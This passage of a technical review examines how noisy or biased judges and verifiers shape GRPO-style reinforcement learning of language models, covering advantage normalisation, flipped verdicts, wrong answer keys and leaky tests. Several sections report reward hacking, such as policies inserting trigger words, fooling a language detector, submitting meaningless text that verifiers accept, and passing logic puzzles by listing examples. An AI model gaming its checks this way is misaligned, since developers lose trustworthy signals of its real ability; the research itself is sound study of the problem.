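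To fix this, Wang and colleagues have a model compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. This greatly reduced reward hacking and improved their model's overall result on UniGenBench, a benchmark introduced in the same paper, by 5.84%. They give the wider spread of win rates as one reason. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they still divide by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1 however spread out the raw rewards were. Replacing scores with win rates can therefore change only the order of the images and their relative spacing. Their other reason, that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one alone, more likely explains the improvement.

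The same arithmetic applies to language models, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a case where they recommend lists of items. The reward was an average over the people who had named suitable items, up to 40 for a prompt in the paper's example. If one list in a group contains an item that a single person named and the other lists contain none, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. One run, on Llama-3.2-3B, became unstable after about 850 steps. But a run on a different model, with a control on length, trained normally, and dividing by the standard deviation helped there. The paper therefore treats the amplification as a worst case.

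Pass-or-fail rewards limit this amplification. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Graded scores have no such limit, so the amplification is mainly a danger with reward models, ratings and rubrics, which developers use when no check exists.

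As a group's scores get closer together, noise in the gradient estimate grows along with bias. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation of a group's scores quadruples this limit. A group whose scores barely differ provides the least information about quality, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it as much weight as any other group.

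### What dropping the division cures

Dr. GRPO, the variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which argues that dividing by each question's own standard deviation weights questions unequally depending on their difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the weights for pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups. If a share p of responses passes, Dr. GRPO gives a small improvement in p the same weight on every question, while GRPO gives it the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO's weight is 2 when half the responses pass and about 10 when 1% or 99% do. When a judge replaces the check, p is the share of responses the judge accepts, so GRPO gives extra weight to questions on which the judge accepts almost nothing or almost everything.

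Without the division, scores of 0.70 and 0.71 produce advantages of −0.005 and +0.005, a hundredth the size of those produced by scores of 0 and 1. A small bias then has a small effect, and the covariance formula describes the expected update exactly. Omitting the division removes the part of the illusory advantage that comes from scaling.

Dr. GRPO does not correct a large judge bias. In the rescored group, it gives both the correct answers and the confident wrong ones an advantage of +0.375, and the other wrong answers −0.625. The judge's error therefore still turns the penalty for confident wrong answers into a reward. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages slows the policy's movement towards what the reward model wrongly favours but doesn't change its direction. With enough training, the policy will still learn to use headings if the judge favours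 them.

Dropping the division also lets arbitrary differences in a judge's score range affect training. Suppose a judge spreads its scores from 2 to 9 on some prompts and from 6 to 7 on others for no good reason. GRPO removes this difference in scale, but under Dr. GRPO the prompts with widely spread scores dominate training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) similarly attributes more stable training to the division, because it evens out the size of the advantages across prompts. Which version works better depends on whether the judge's narrow score ranges reflect real similarity between the responses or only how the judge tends to score.

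GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token of a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong one. Dr. GRPO also removes this division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the division may account for some of the growth in response length during R1-Zero's training. So a developer who sees responses getting longer can't assume that the judge is the cause.

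### Random errors in a pass-or-fail judge

The effect of random errors by a pass/fail judge depends on its false-positive rate ρ⁺, its false-negative rate ρ⁻ and the share w of the policy's responses that are wrong. Youden's index, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is the rate at which right responses pass minus the rate at which wrong ones pass. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin toss and negative for a judge that passes wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones.

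Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this does to the advantage. The average reward is m = (1 − w)(1 − ρ⁻) + wρ⁺, which simplifies to 1 − ρ⁻ − Jw, and the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). Subtracting m from the average reward of each type of response and dividing by σ gives

- Jw/σ for a right response, on average
- −J(1 − w)/σ for a wrong one

The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. For the judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of right ones, with a policy that is wrong 80% of the time, J is 0.70, m is 0.19 and σ is 0.39. The gap is then 1.78, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. Without the division by σ, the gap is J, which falls from 1 for a perfect judge to 0.70 for this one. Gupta and Joshi write that the group baseline removes the false-positive rate and leaves a signal scaled by J.

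Rad and colleagues then treat training as competition between right and wrong responses, in which the sign of J decides the winner:

- If J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero.
- If J is zero, training has no direction and accuracy drifts.
- If J is negative, wrong responses take over.

On this account, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. A judge with J = 0.5 would need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. The final result stays the same only if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward balances the pull toward the reference policy, so a weaker reward signal also lowers final accuracy.

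They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight responses per group and no KL penalty. They used a test suite to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
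|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The theory predicts this order, and the change of direction near J = 0 is clear. Training stopped while the noisier runs were still well behind, so the experiment did not test whether all settings with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy.

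The two settings with J = 0.3 show that J is not the whole story, since accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their prediction about how fast the last errors disappear. But that prediction points the other way: late in training, errors should vanish faster when the judge never rejects a right answer. The gap formula explains the result better. At the start, with 12.8% of programs correct, a judge that rejects 70% of right programs passes about 4% of all responses, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. A judge that accepts 70% of wrong programs passes 74% of responses, which makes σ 0.44 and the gap 0.68. When passes are rare, each one stands out more. (This treats all problems as equally hard, which they aren't.)

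At J = −0.1, accuracy collapsed much faster than the theory predicts. By the same formula, the initial push towards wrong programs should be about a fifteenth as strong as the push towards right ones with perfect verdicts, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, compared with a rise of 8 points with perfect verdicts. Responses that ran over the length limit got no reward even if they were on the way to a correct program, and the paper suggests that this lowered the effective J further. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of task.

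The most important limit is that the flips did not depend on what the program looked like. In the rescored group above, the judge accepts both right answers and three of the six wrong ones, the confident ones, so J is 0.5 and the theory predicts that the model will still learn, but more slowly. Yet the confident wrong answers get the same advantage as the right ones, so J is zero when only those wrong answers are counted. As training removes the unconfident wrong answers, the judge accepts a growing share of the errors that remain, and the overall J also falls towards zero. Measuring J only once, before training, would not detect this fall.

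Rad and colleagues' model groups responses into recurring ways of solving a problem. It predicts that, among those earning the same reward, the most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If the two right answers form one such group and the three confident wrong answers form another, the model suggests that the wrong answers would displace the right ones.

### A bias with a perfect verifier

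The group mean is an estimate from a few samples, and Yang, Chen and colleagues found in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) that it can be biased in a predictable direction even if every verdict is correct. They considered only groups that contain both passes and fails, since the others produce no update. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its mean can't be below 0.125, and on average it is 0.176. The baseline is therefore too high and the advantages are too low. On easy problems, the baseline is too low and wrong answers get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, because the standard deviation is computed from the same group.

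The result is narrower than the title suggests. Yang and colleagues state that the bias disappears when the average includes all groups, even those with equal rewards. Those groups contribute an update of zero, which the average in the covariance formula already includes. DAPO discards them and samples replacements, which divides the average update by the probability of a mixed group. For the problem with a 10% success rate, that probability is 57%, so the average update grows by a factor of 1.76. For advantages without the division, this changes how much weight a prompt has but not which of its responses the policy moves towards.

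They also propose giving more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The gain may come simply from a better choice of weights. A judge's errors affect training indirectly through these weights, because a prompt counts as hard if the judge accepts few responses to it, whatever their quality. The judge's severity therefore changes how much the policy learns from each prompt.

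### Errors that a whole group shares

The eight responses in a group come from one policy answering one prompt and often look alike, so a checker's mistakes on them may not be independent. A common defence of the group baseline, that averaging over eight scores dilutes any one mistake, depends on that independence. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems, written by Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored by four rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By the formula that reduced nine judges to about two, eight responses carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

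The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was 0.69 for square roots, 0.66 for intervals and 0.47 for fractions, but nearly zero for percent signs and units. It was only 0.09 for trailing spaces, although stray spaces and punctuation had caused most rejections in Xin's audit of rewritten answers. The problem usually determines whether the answer is a square root, whereas a stray space turns up in one response and not in the next.

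The 0.53 figure may overstate how much a checker's mistakes cluster. Some problems are harder than others, and Xin did not separate their difficulty from the form of their answers. The calculation also used the checkers' verdicts without human labels, so it may partly reflect wrong answers rather than wrong verdicts. Recomputing the advantages with each checker changed the sign of one or more advantages in at most 0.83% of groups, but this share only measures how often the checkers' rules disagree with one another.

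For a judge that gives graded scores, errors shared by the whole group are the least harmful kind. An error common to all eight scores makes the mean less accurate, but subtracting the mean removes that error from every advantage. If the errors are additive, a correlation of 0.53 between them cuts their variance in the advantages by 53%.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, errors shared by a whole group of answers remove the learning signal. Suppose two checkers each reject a quarter of all correct answers. The first does so at random, which slows learning on every problem. The second rejects every correct answer to a quarter of the problems because it can't parse their form, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Both have an average J of 0.75, but a policy trained with the second never learns the problems it can't parse, because every answer to them gets zero reward. Xin suggests that correlated errors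 act mainly in this way, making whole groups uniformly right or wrong. Corrections that adjust the gradient for a verifier's average error rates would not distinguish the two checkers, because their averages are the same.

### Judging responses against each other

The covariance formula also needs the assumption that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in its group. Pairwise judging violates this assumption. If a response's reward is the share of the other responses in the group that it beats, every win for one response is a loss for another.

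Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive what GRPO then optimises. For a group of K responses and without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update raises

(the response's own reward) − 1/(K − 1) × (its effect on the total reward of the others)

A response gains by scoring well and by making its groupmates score badly. Under ordinary rewards, the groupmates' scores don't depend on the response, so only its own score matters. But when a reward is meant to benefit the group, the baseline penalizes a response for raising its groupmates' scores. In a group of two, a bonus for giving different answers goes to both responses equally and cancels. In a group of eight, GRPO keeps only three sevenths of the bonus's intended weight.

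They demonstrated the damage by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions. With two responses per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A version of GRPO that credits each response with what it adds to the whole group lowered the error to 0.08. These experiments rewarded diversity and did not test biased judges, but a judge that penalizes a response for repeating others in its group would create the same conflict.

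Win rates are a different case, because the developer wants responses that beat the others. The tournament only makes win rates count K/(K − 1) times as much as a reward that depends on the response alone, or 1.14 times in a group of eight. The larger problem is that comparisons can turn a small bias into a large advantage. Suppose eight answers are equally good but differ in length by a few words, and the judge always picks the longer one. The win rates run from 0 to 1, and the longest answer gets an advantage of +1.53. Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't help as it did with scores of 0.70 and 0.71, because the comparisons have already discarded the size of the differences.

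Position bias, by contrast, should do little systematic harm here, however badly it affects a benchmark. The order of two sampled responses is unrelated to their content, so a preference for the first position adds noise to the win rates without training the policy toward any particular habit.

Developers also can't detect reward hacking from the average win rate within a group. Without ties, that average is always one half, so the reward curve stays flat whether the policy is improving or only learning to write answers slightly longer than its other answers. To tell the two apart, developers need a reference reward from outside the group.

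## Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

To find out which errors do lasting damage, researchers take a task that has an accurate checker, corrupt some of the checker's verdicts and train a model on them. The accurate checker serves as the reference reward. In some of these experiments models learn well even when many verdicts are wrong, but in others the wrong verdicts ruin training.

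Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error. A random error affects right or wrong responses with a fixed probability, whatever they contain. A systematic error depends on a feature of the prompt or response, so the policy may learn to produce or avoid that feature.

### Verdicts flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO and reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Training collapsed when rewards were reversed on 50% of questions.

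Another of their experiments makes this tolerance less impressive. They ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", with 0.025 points each. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, so most of the rise from 5% didn't require checking answers. The peak was 5.6 percentage points higher with accurate rewards, and only 1.8 points higher when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. As training on the phrase reward continued, accuracy fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

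Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test with GRPO on short Python problems. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In randomly chosen groups, they reversed every test result for all 16 programs. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.487 on 90 validation problems. Each setting had three to six runs:

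| Groups reversed | Best score in training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | – |
| 10% | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 20% | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 30% | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

The model improved somewhat even at 50% because a response without a proper code block always lost 0.25 points, so the model still learned formatting from the reward.

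The group baseline explains the tolerance. Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The average push keeps 60% of its original size when p is 20%, and 20% when p is 40%. Its direction stays the same until p reaches 50%.

Errors that hit single responses may do more harm than errors that hit whole groups. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they reversed the results of 10% of individual programs and 0.891 when they reversed those of 10% of groups, though only two runs support the lower figure. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and reversed the results for whole questions because they thought errors on single responses would only slow learning.

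Scattered errors could hurt training when, for example, all 16 programs in a group are correct, which happens often with a strong policy. Reversing every verdict in the group gives 16 zeros, so every advantage is still zero. Reversing each program's verdict with a probability of 10% changes at least one verdict in 81% of such groups. If only one program is rejected, it gets an advantage of −3.87 even though it is correct.

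In the Python experiment, the software generated new random errors each time a problem came up, so no particular error repeatedly increased the model's reward. Real verifiers make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises.

### Errors with a trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such repeated mistakes on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate without limit and check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four responses per sum. Each run used a verifier with one deliberate fault. The table gives the accuracy on 500 new sums:

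| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
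| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With random errors, accuracy rose more slowly but ended fairly close to the level reached without errors, in line with Rad and colleagues' theory. This pattern held better for Qwen3 than for OLMo3, which was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

Systematic rejections also only delayed training, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then got better at arithmetic, but they had also learned unwanted behavior.

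When the verifier accepted answers within a set margin of the right one, accuracy rose at first and then plateaued. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so all four responses in a group usually got the same reward. That left no learning signal.

**Collapse.** Rewarding the word "python" destroyed the ability to do the sums, although rewarding "Certainly" only limited its improvement.

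### Why "Certainly" stalls learning and "python" destroys it

Either word guarantees a reward. At the start, a response without the rewarded word passes only if its answer is right, which happens about one time in five. Training therefore makes the word more common, and learning stops once every response contains it.

The word affects how the policy writes the rest of its answer. After "Certainly", the policy wrote an ordinary worked solution and mostly calculated correctly, but after "Python" it wrote a block of code followed by made-up output, because it could not run code. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

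Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing a trigger t would have had under an accurate verifier:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

where A* is the advantage computed from the true rewards. In the earlier group of eight with two right answers (+1.73 each) and six wrong ones (−0.58 each), a phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or +0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, the value is −0.58.

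To test the idea, they took three-word phrases that OLMo3 already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
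| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare, because right answers tended to contain them. Accuracy then plateaued. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage was dangerous only if it was common. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering.

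"Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was less than half as common at the start. It would appear at least once in 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for "reason step by". Only right answers therefore earned rewards in most groups, and the phrase disappeared before it could become dominant.

Each phrase had only one run, and 18 runs hit a time limit before reaching the planned 300 steps, so these results show a tendency rather than a precise threshold. Single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases.

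### Why a low starting error rate does not predict safety

If the untrained model seldom writes a trigger word, a verifier that rewards the word makes few mistakes on that model's responses. Its false-positive rate starts near zero and its Youden's index starts near 1, the maximum. The policy can still collapse, because training changes how often the word appears.

Training can get worse even when the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, then removed the margin on one side. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training on it gave worse results, especially for OLMo3. When the margin covers both sides, a model is most likely to land inside it by aiming at the right answer. A one-sided margin puts the right answer at the edge, so aiming further inside the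 margin is safer.

The same fault can also affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. But it could already produce nearly right answers, and it collapsed under most of the tolerances that had only caused a plateau in the other models.

A false positive is therefore exploitable if it depends on something the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the policy had difficulty producing answers in that range, and in most settings the errors only delayed training. Exploitation also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards the trigger. When it rewarded only half of the wrong responses containing "python", the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost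 as well as with an accurate verifier.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the accurate verifier on some steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one in two. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and had no further effect, while the policy continued to learn arithmetic from the accurate one.

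The three outcomes also appeared in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experiments cover one arithmetic task with artificial faults, and a real verifier may have many faults that interact.

### Wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes

An incorrect answer key produces a more natural systematic error. It always rejects the right answer to a question and rewards the same wrong one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied such keys using wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems.

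Earlier research used the same collection and reported large gains from labels that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang found that 8 of 20 sampled labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, an LLM judge and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the collection, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

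Training on these wrong labels gave 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on other competition problems. This was about the same as, or worse than, rewarding any answer in the required box. The model therefore seems to have learned the format but no mathematics from the wrong labels. With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

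The wrong labels were easy to learn because they came from the model's own answers. The model's average training reward with them was 149% higher than with right labels, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought this run was going much better. Using random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as labels did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its untrained accuracy. This may be because only accidental matches earned a reward, and a lone match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

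*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for random errors by adjusting rewards using the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections on data with 50% wrong labels. Even with the true error rates, it did not consistently beat plain GRPO. You can't tell from an average error rate which questions have wrong labels.

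Ordinary human mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database-query tasks from the BIRD training set and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Rajan's audit of software tests left open whether training on leaky tests makes a model worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, the collection that Plesner and colleagues had used. One set of runs rewarded the model using the original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each set had five runs, and each run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

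The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the models trained on the larger test sets were only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that any loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the result is well within that limit.

The leaks did reward bad code. An audit of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set found that about 48% were wrong, while the others failed because of peculiarities in the tests. But the share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. There is no sign that the policy learned to look for weak tests.

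The faults that Egashira and colleagues injected work on every sum, so a model can exploit them all the time by learning one habit. A gap in the tests for one Python task accepts a program with a specific error, but that program earns no reward on the next task. This probably explains why such gaps did little harm, though the models were small and 400 steps may also have been too few for exploitation to develop. Zhang also found no growth in exploitation over twice as many steps.

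Another weakness of the comparison is that the larger test sets did not include the original tests, so they were not stricter in every respect. The final evaluation also used the same type of generated tests.

### A logic checker that models learned to satisfy

A fixed checking program can also have a loophole that works across a class of tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) uses SLR-Bench, whose puzzles ask a model to find a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The checker confirms that the rule covers every example it should and no others. An answer that lists the right examples by name can pass, although it contains no general rule.

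To detect such shortcuts, the paper alters the puzzle but keeps its logical structure, for instance by renaming the objects. A real rule still works after the change, while a list of the old names fails. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo3, which were trained with RLVR, consistently produced shortcuts, while GPT-4 models and Ministral, which were trained without it, produced none.

These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't establish that RLVR was the cause. A training experiment in the paper gives better evidence. It used the same pipeline for every model and changed only the verifier. With the ordinary checker, a gap opened between scores on the original puzzles and scores on the altered ones. With a checker that also tested the altered puzzles, the gap stayed near zero throughout. No verdict in this experiment was random or a matter of opinion. The ordinary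 checker applied its rule exactly, but the rule required less than the task did.

### Cheap judges that trained good models

An imprecise judge can still provide a useful reward. In the Python experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests, while a 4-billion-parameter judge gave 0.704. Each figure comes from a single run.

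In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) extended this work to rubric rewards on medical, legal and financial questions. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with different LLM judges. No program can determine the right grade for these answers, so they used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as the reference. If these models share a bias with the training judges, the comparison cannot reveal it.

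Gemma 4 26B came within an average of 1 point of the best judge in each setting and cost 98.8% less to run than the reference judges. It achieved about 95% of the available improvement. But the researchers chose it after seeing the training results, so a developer picking a judge in advance might do worse.

Agreement with the reference judges predicted training results poorly. On the difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 as a judge, and Qwen3-8B had about the same score. F1 combines the share of a judge's accepted criteria that were right with the share of right criteria that it accepted. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave one of the best results, but the policy trained with Qwen3-8B ended below its untrained level. F1 counts every error equally, whether or not the policy can exploit it.

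Very weak judges can still ruin training. Training with LFM2 24B as the judge, which had an F1 score of 0.54 on the difficult medical questions, left the 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting level.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Some papers reach opposing conclusions from losses of similar size. Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points. Replacing half of the labels with wrong ones reduced the performance of Zhu and Kang's model by about 3%. Lv and colleagues call the method robust because they compare the loss with the large improvement over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang call the noise destructive because they compare the loss with what accurate labels would have achieved.

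The remaining disagreement depends on how consistently an error rewards the same behaviour. Randomly flipped rewards favour no particular behaviour, so their effects largely cancel. A wrong label or a missing test rewards the same mistake each time, but only on one question, so the harm depends on how many questions have such faults and how readily the policy makes those mistakes. If the policy can trigger an error in the same way on every question, training on any of them reinforces the same behaviour.

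Short training runs can be misleading about both kinds of error. Random errors slow learning, so a delay can look like a permanent loss if training ends early. OLMo3's 13.5-point gap may be such a delay. A model also takes time to learn to exploit a reward, so a dangerous reward can look safe at first. Lv and colleagues' phrase reward would have seemed nearly as good as a real check if they had stopped training when performance peaked.

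The starting model also matters. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated reversed rewards poorly and did worse than Qwen2.5-7B even with accurate ones, which they attribute to Llama's weaker reasoning. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence of how much error another model can withstand.

A policy can exploit a rule-based reward, and using a learned reward does not make exploitation inevitable. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stalled because the fixed rule in Xin's cascade allowed a rounding tolerance of one part in ten thousand. A judge that makes many more mistakes than such a rule can train a better model if the policy can't learn a habit that reliably earns reward from those mistakes.

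## What a model takes over from the judge that trained it

A judge scores only the responses a model writes during training, but people use the finished model on other prompts. The judge's errors therefore matter most if they change how the model answers those prompts. Such changes are easiest to find on tasks with an answer key, because researchers can train one model on a judge's verdicts and another on the key, then compare the two on new questions.

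### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse model

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using different verifiers. One verifier was the Math-Verify rule alone. Two others added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that re-examined every response the rule had rejected. One of these used the model as DeepSeek had released it, and the other used it after the researchers had fine-tuned it to verify answers.

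They also tested both versions on a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepted:

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 41.0 |
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
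| Rule, then released model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rule, then fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned model was the better verifier on both measures, yet adding it to the rule barely improved the result. The score of 55.6 comes from the best version saved during that run, and later versions were worse. The training reward jumped at about step 450. For reference, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o re-score each saved version's responses to 1,000 training problems, and these scores fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to submit text with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted.

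When Huang and colleagues submitted meaningless symbols as answers, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of them and the released model accepted 23.6%. The verifier's accuracy did not indicate this weakness.

The released model was therefore nearly as easy to fool, but the policy trained on it never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger policy still could. xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier that gives its verdict without first reasoning in words, accepted almost no such answers. When they trained a policy on it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout.

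### What spreads to new questions

Submitting empty text earns a reward on every problem, so the habit's spread is not surprising. But most of a judge's verdicts are about one answer to one question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what a policy learns from these verdicts.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. Some runs graded answers with an answer key, and others used one of five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw no reference answer. Two other graders had more information: Claude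 Sonnet 5.5, and one of the open judges with the reference answer in its prompt.

The open judges return a probability that an answer is correct, and Yue and Vance set the threshold for acceptance. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore also raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

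Rewarded mistakes mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorised each rewarded mistake separately. On new questions, it accepted only 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance.

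**Correct verdicts** hardly carried over to new questions either. The graders' knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance also tested whether a policy trained on an answer key had learned which of its own answers to trust. They had the untrained policy answer each new question 32 times and abstain where its answers agreed least, as often as the trained policy abstained. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained on the key scored 0.8 points below the untrained policy with this rule. Those trained on Sonnet's verdicts scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained by the judge with the reference scored 1.0 above, but both of these gains could be chance.

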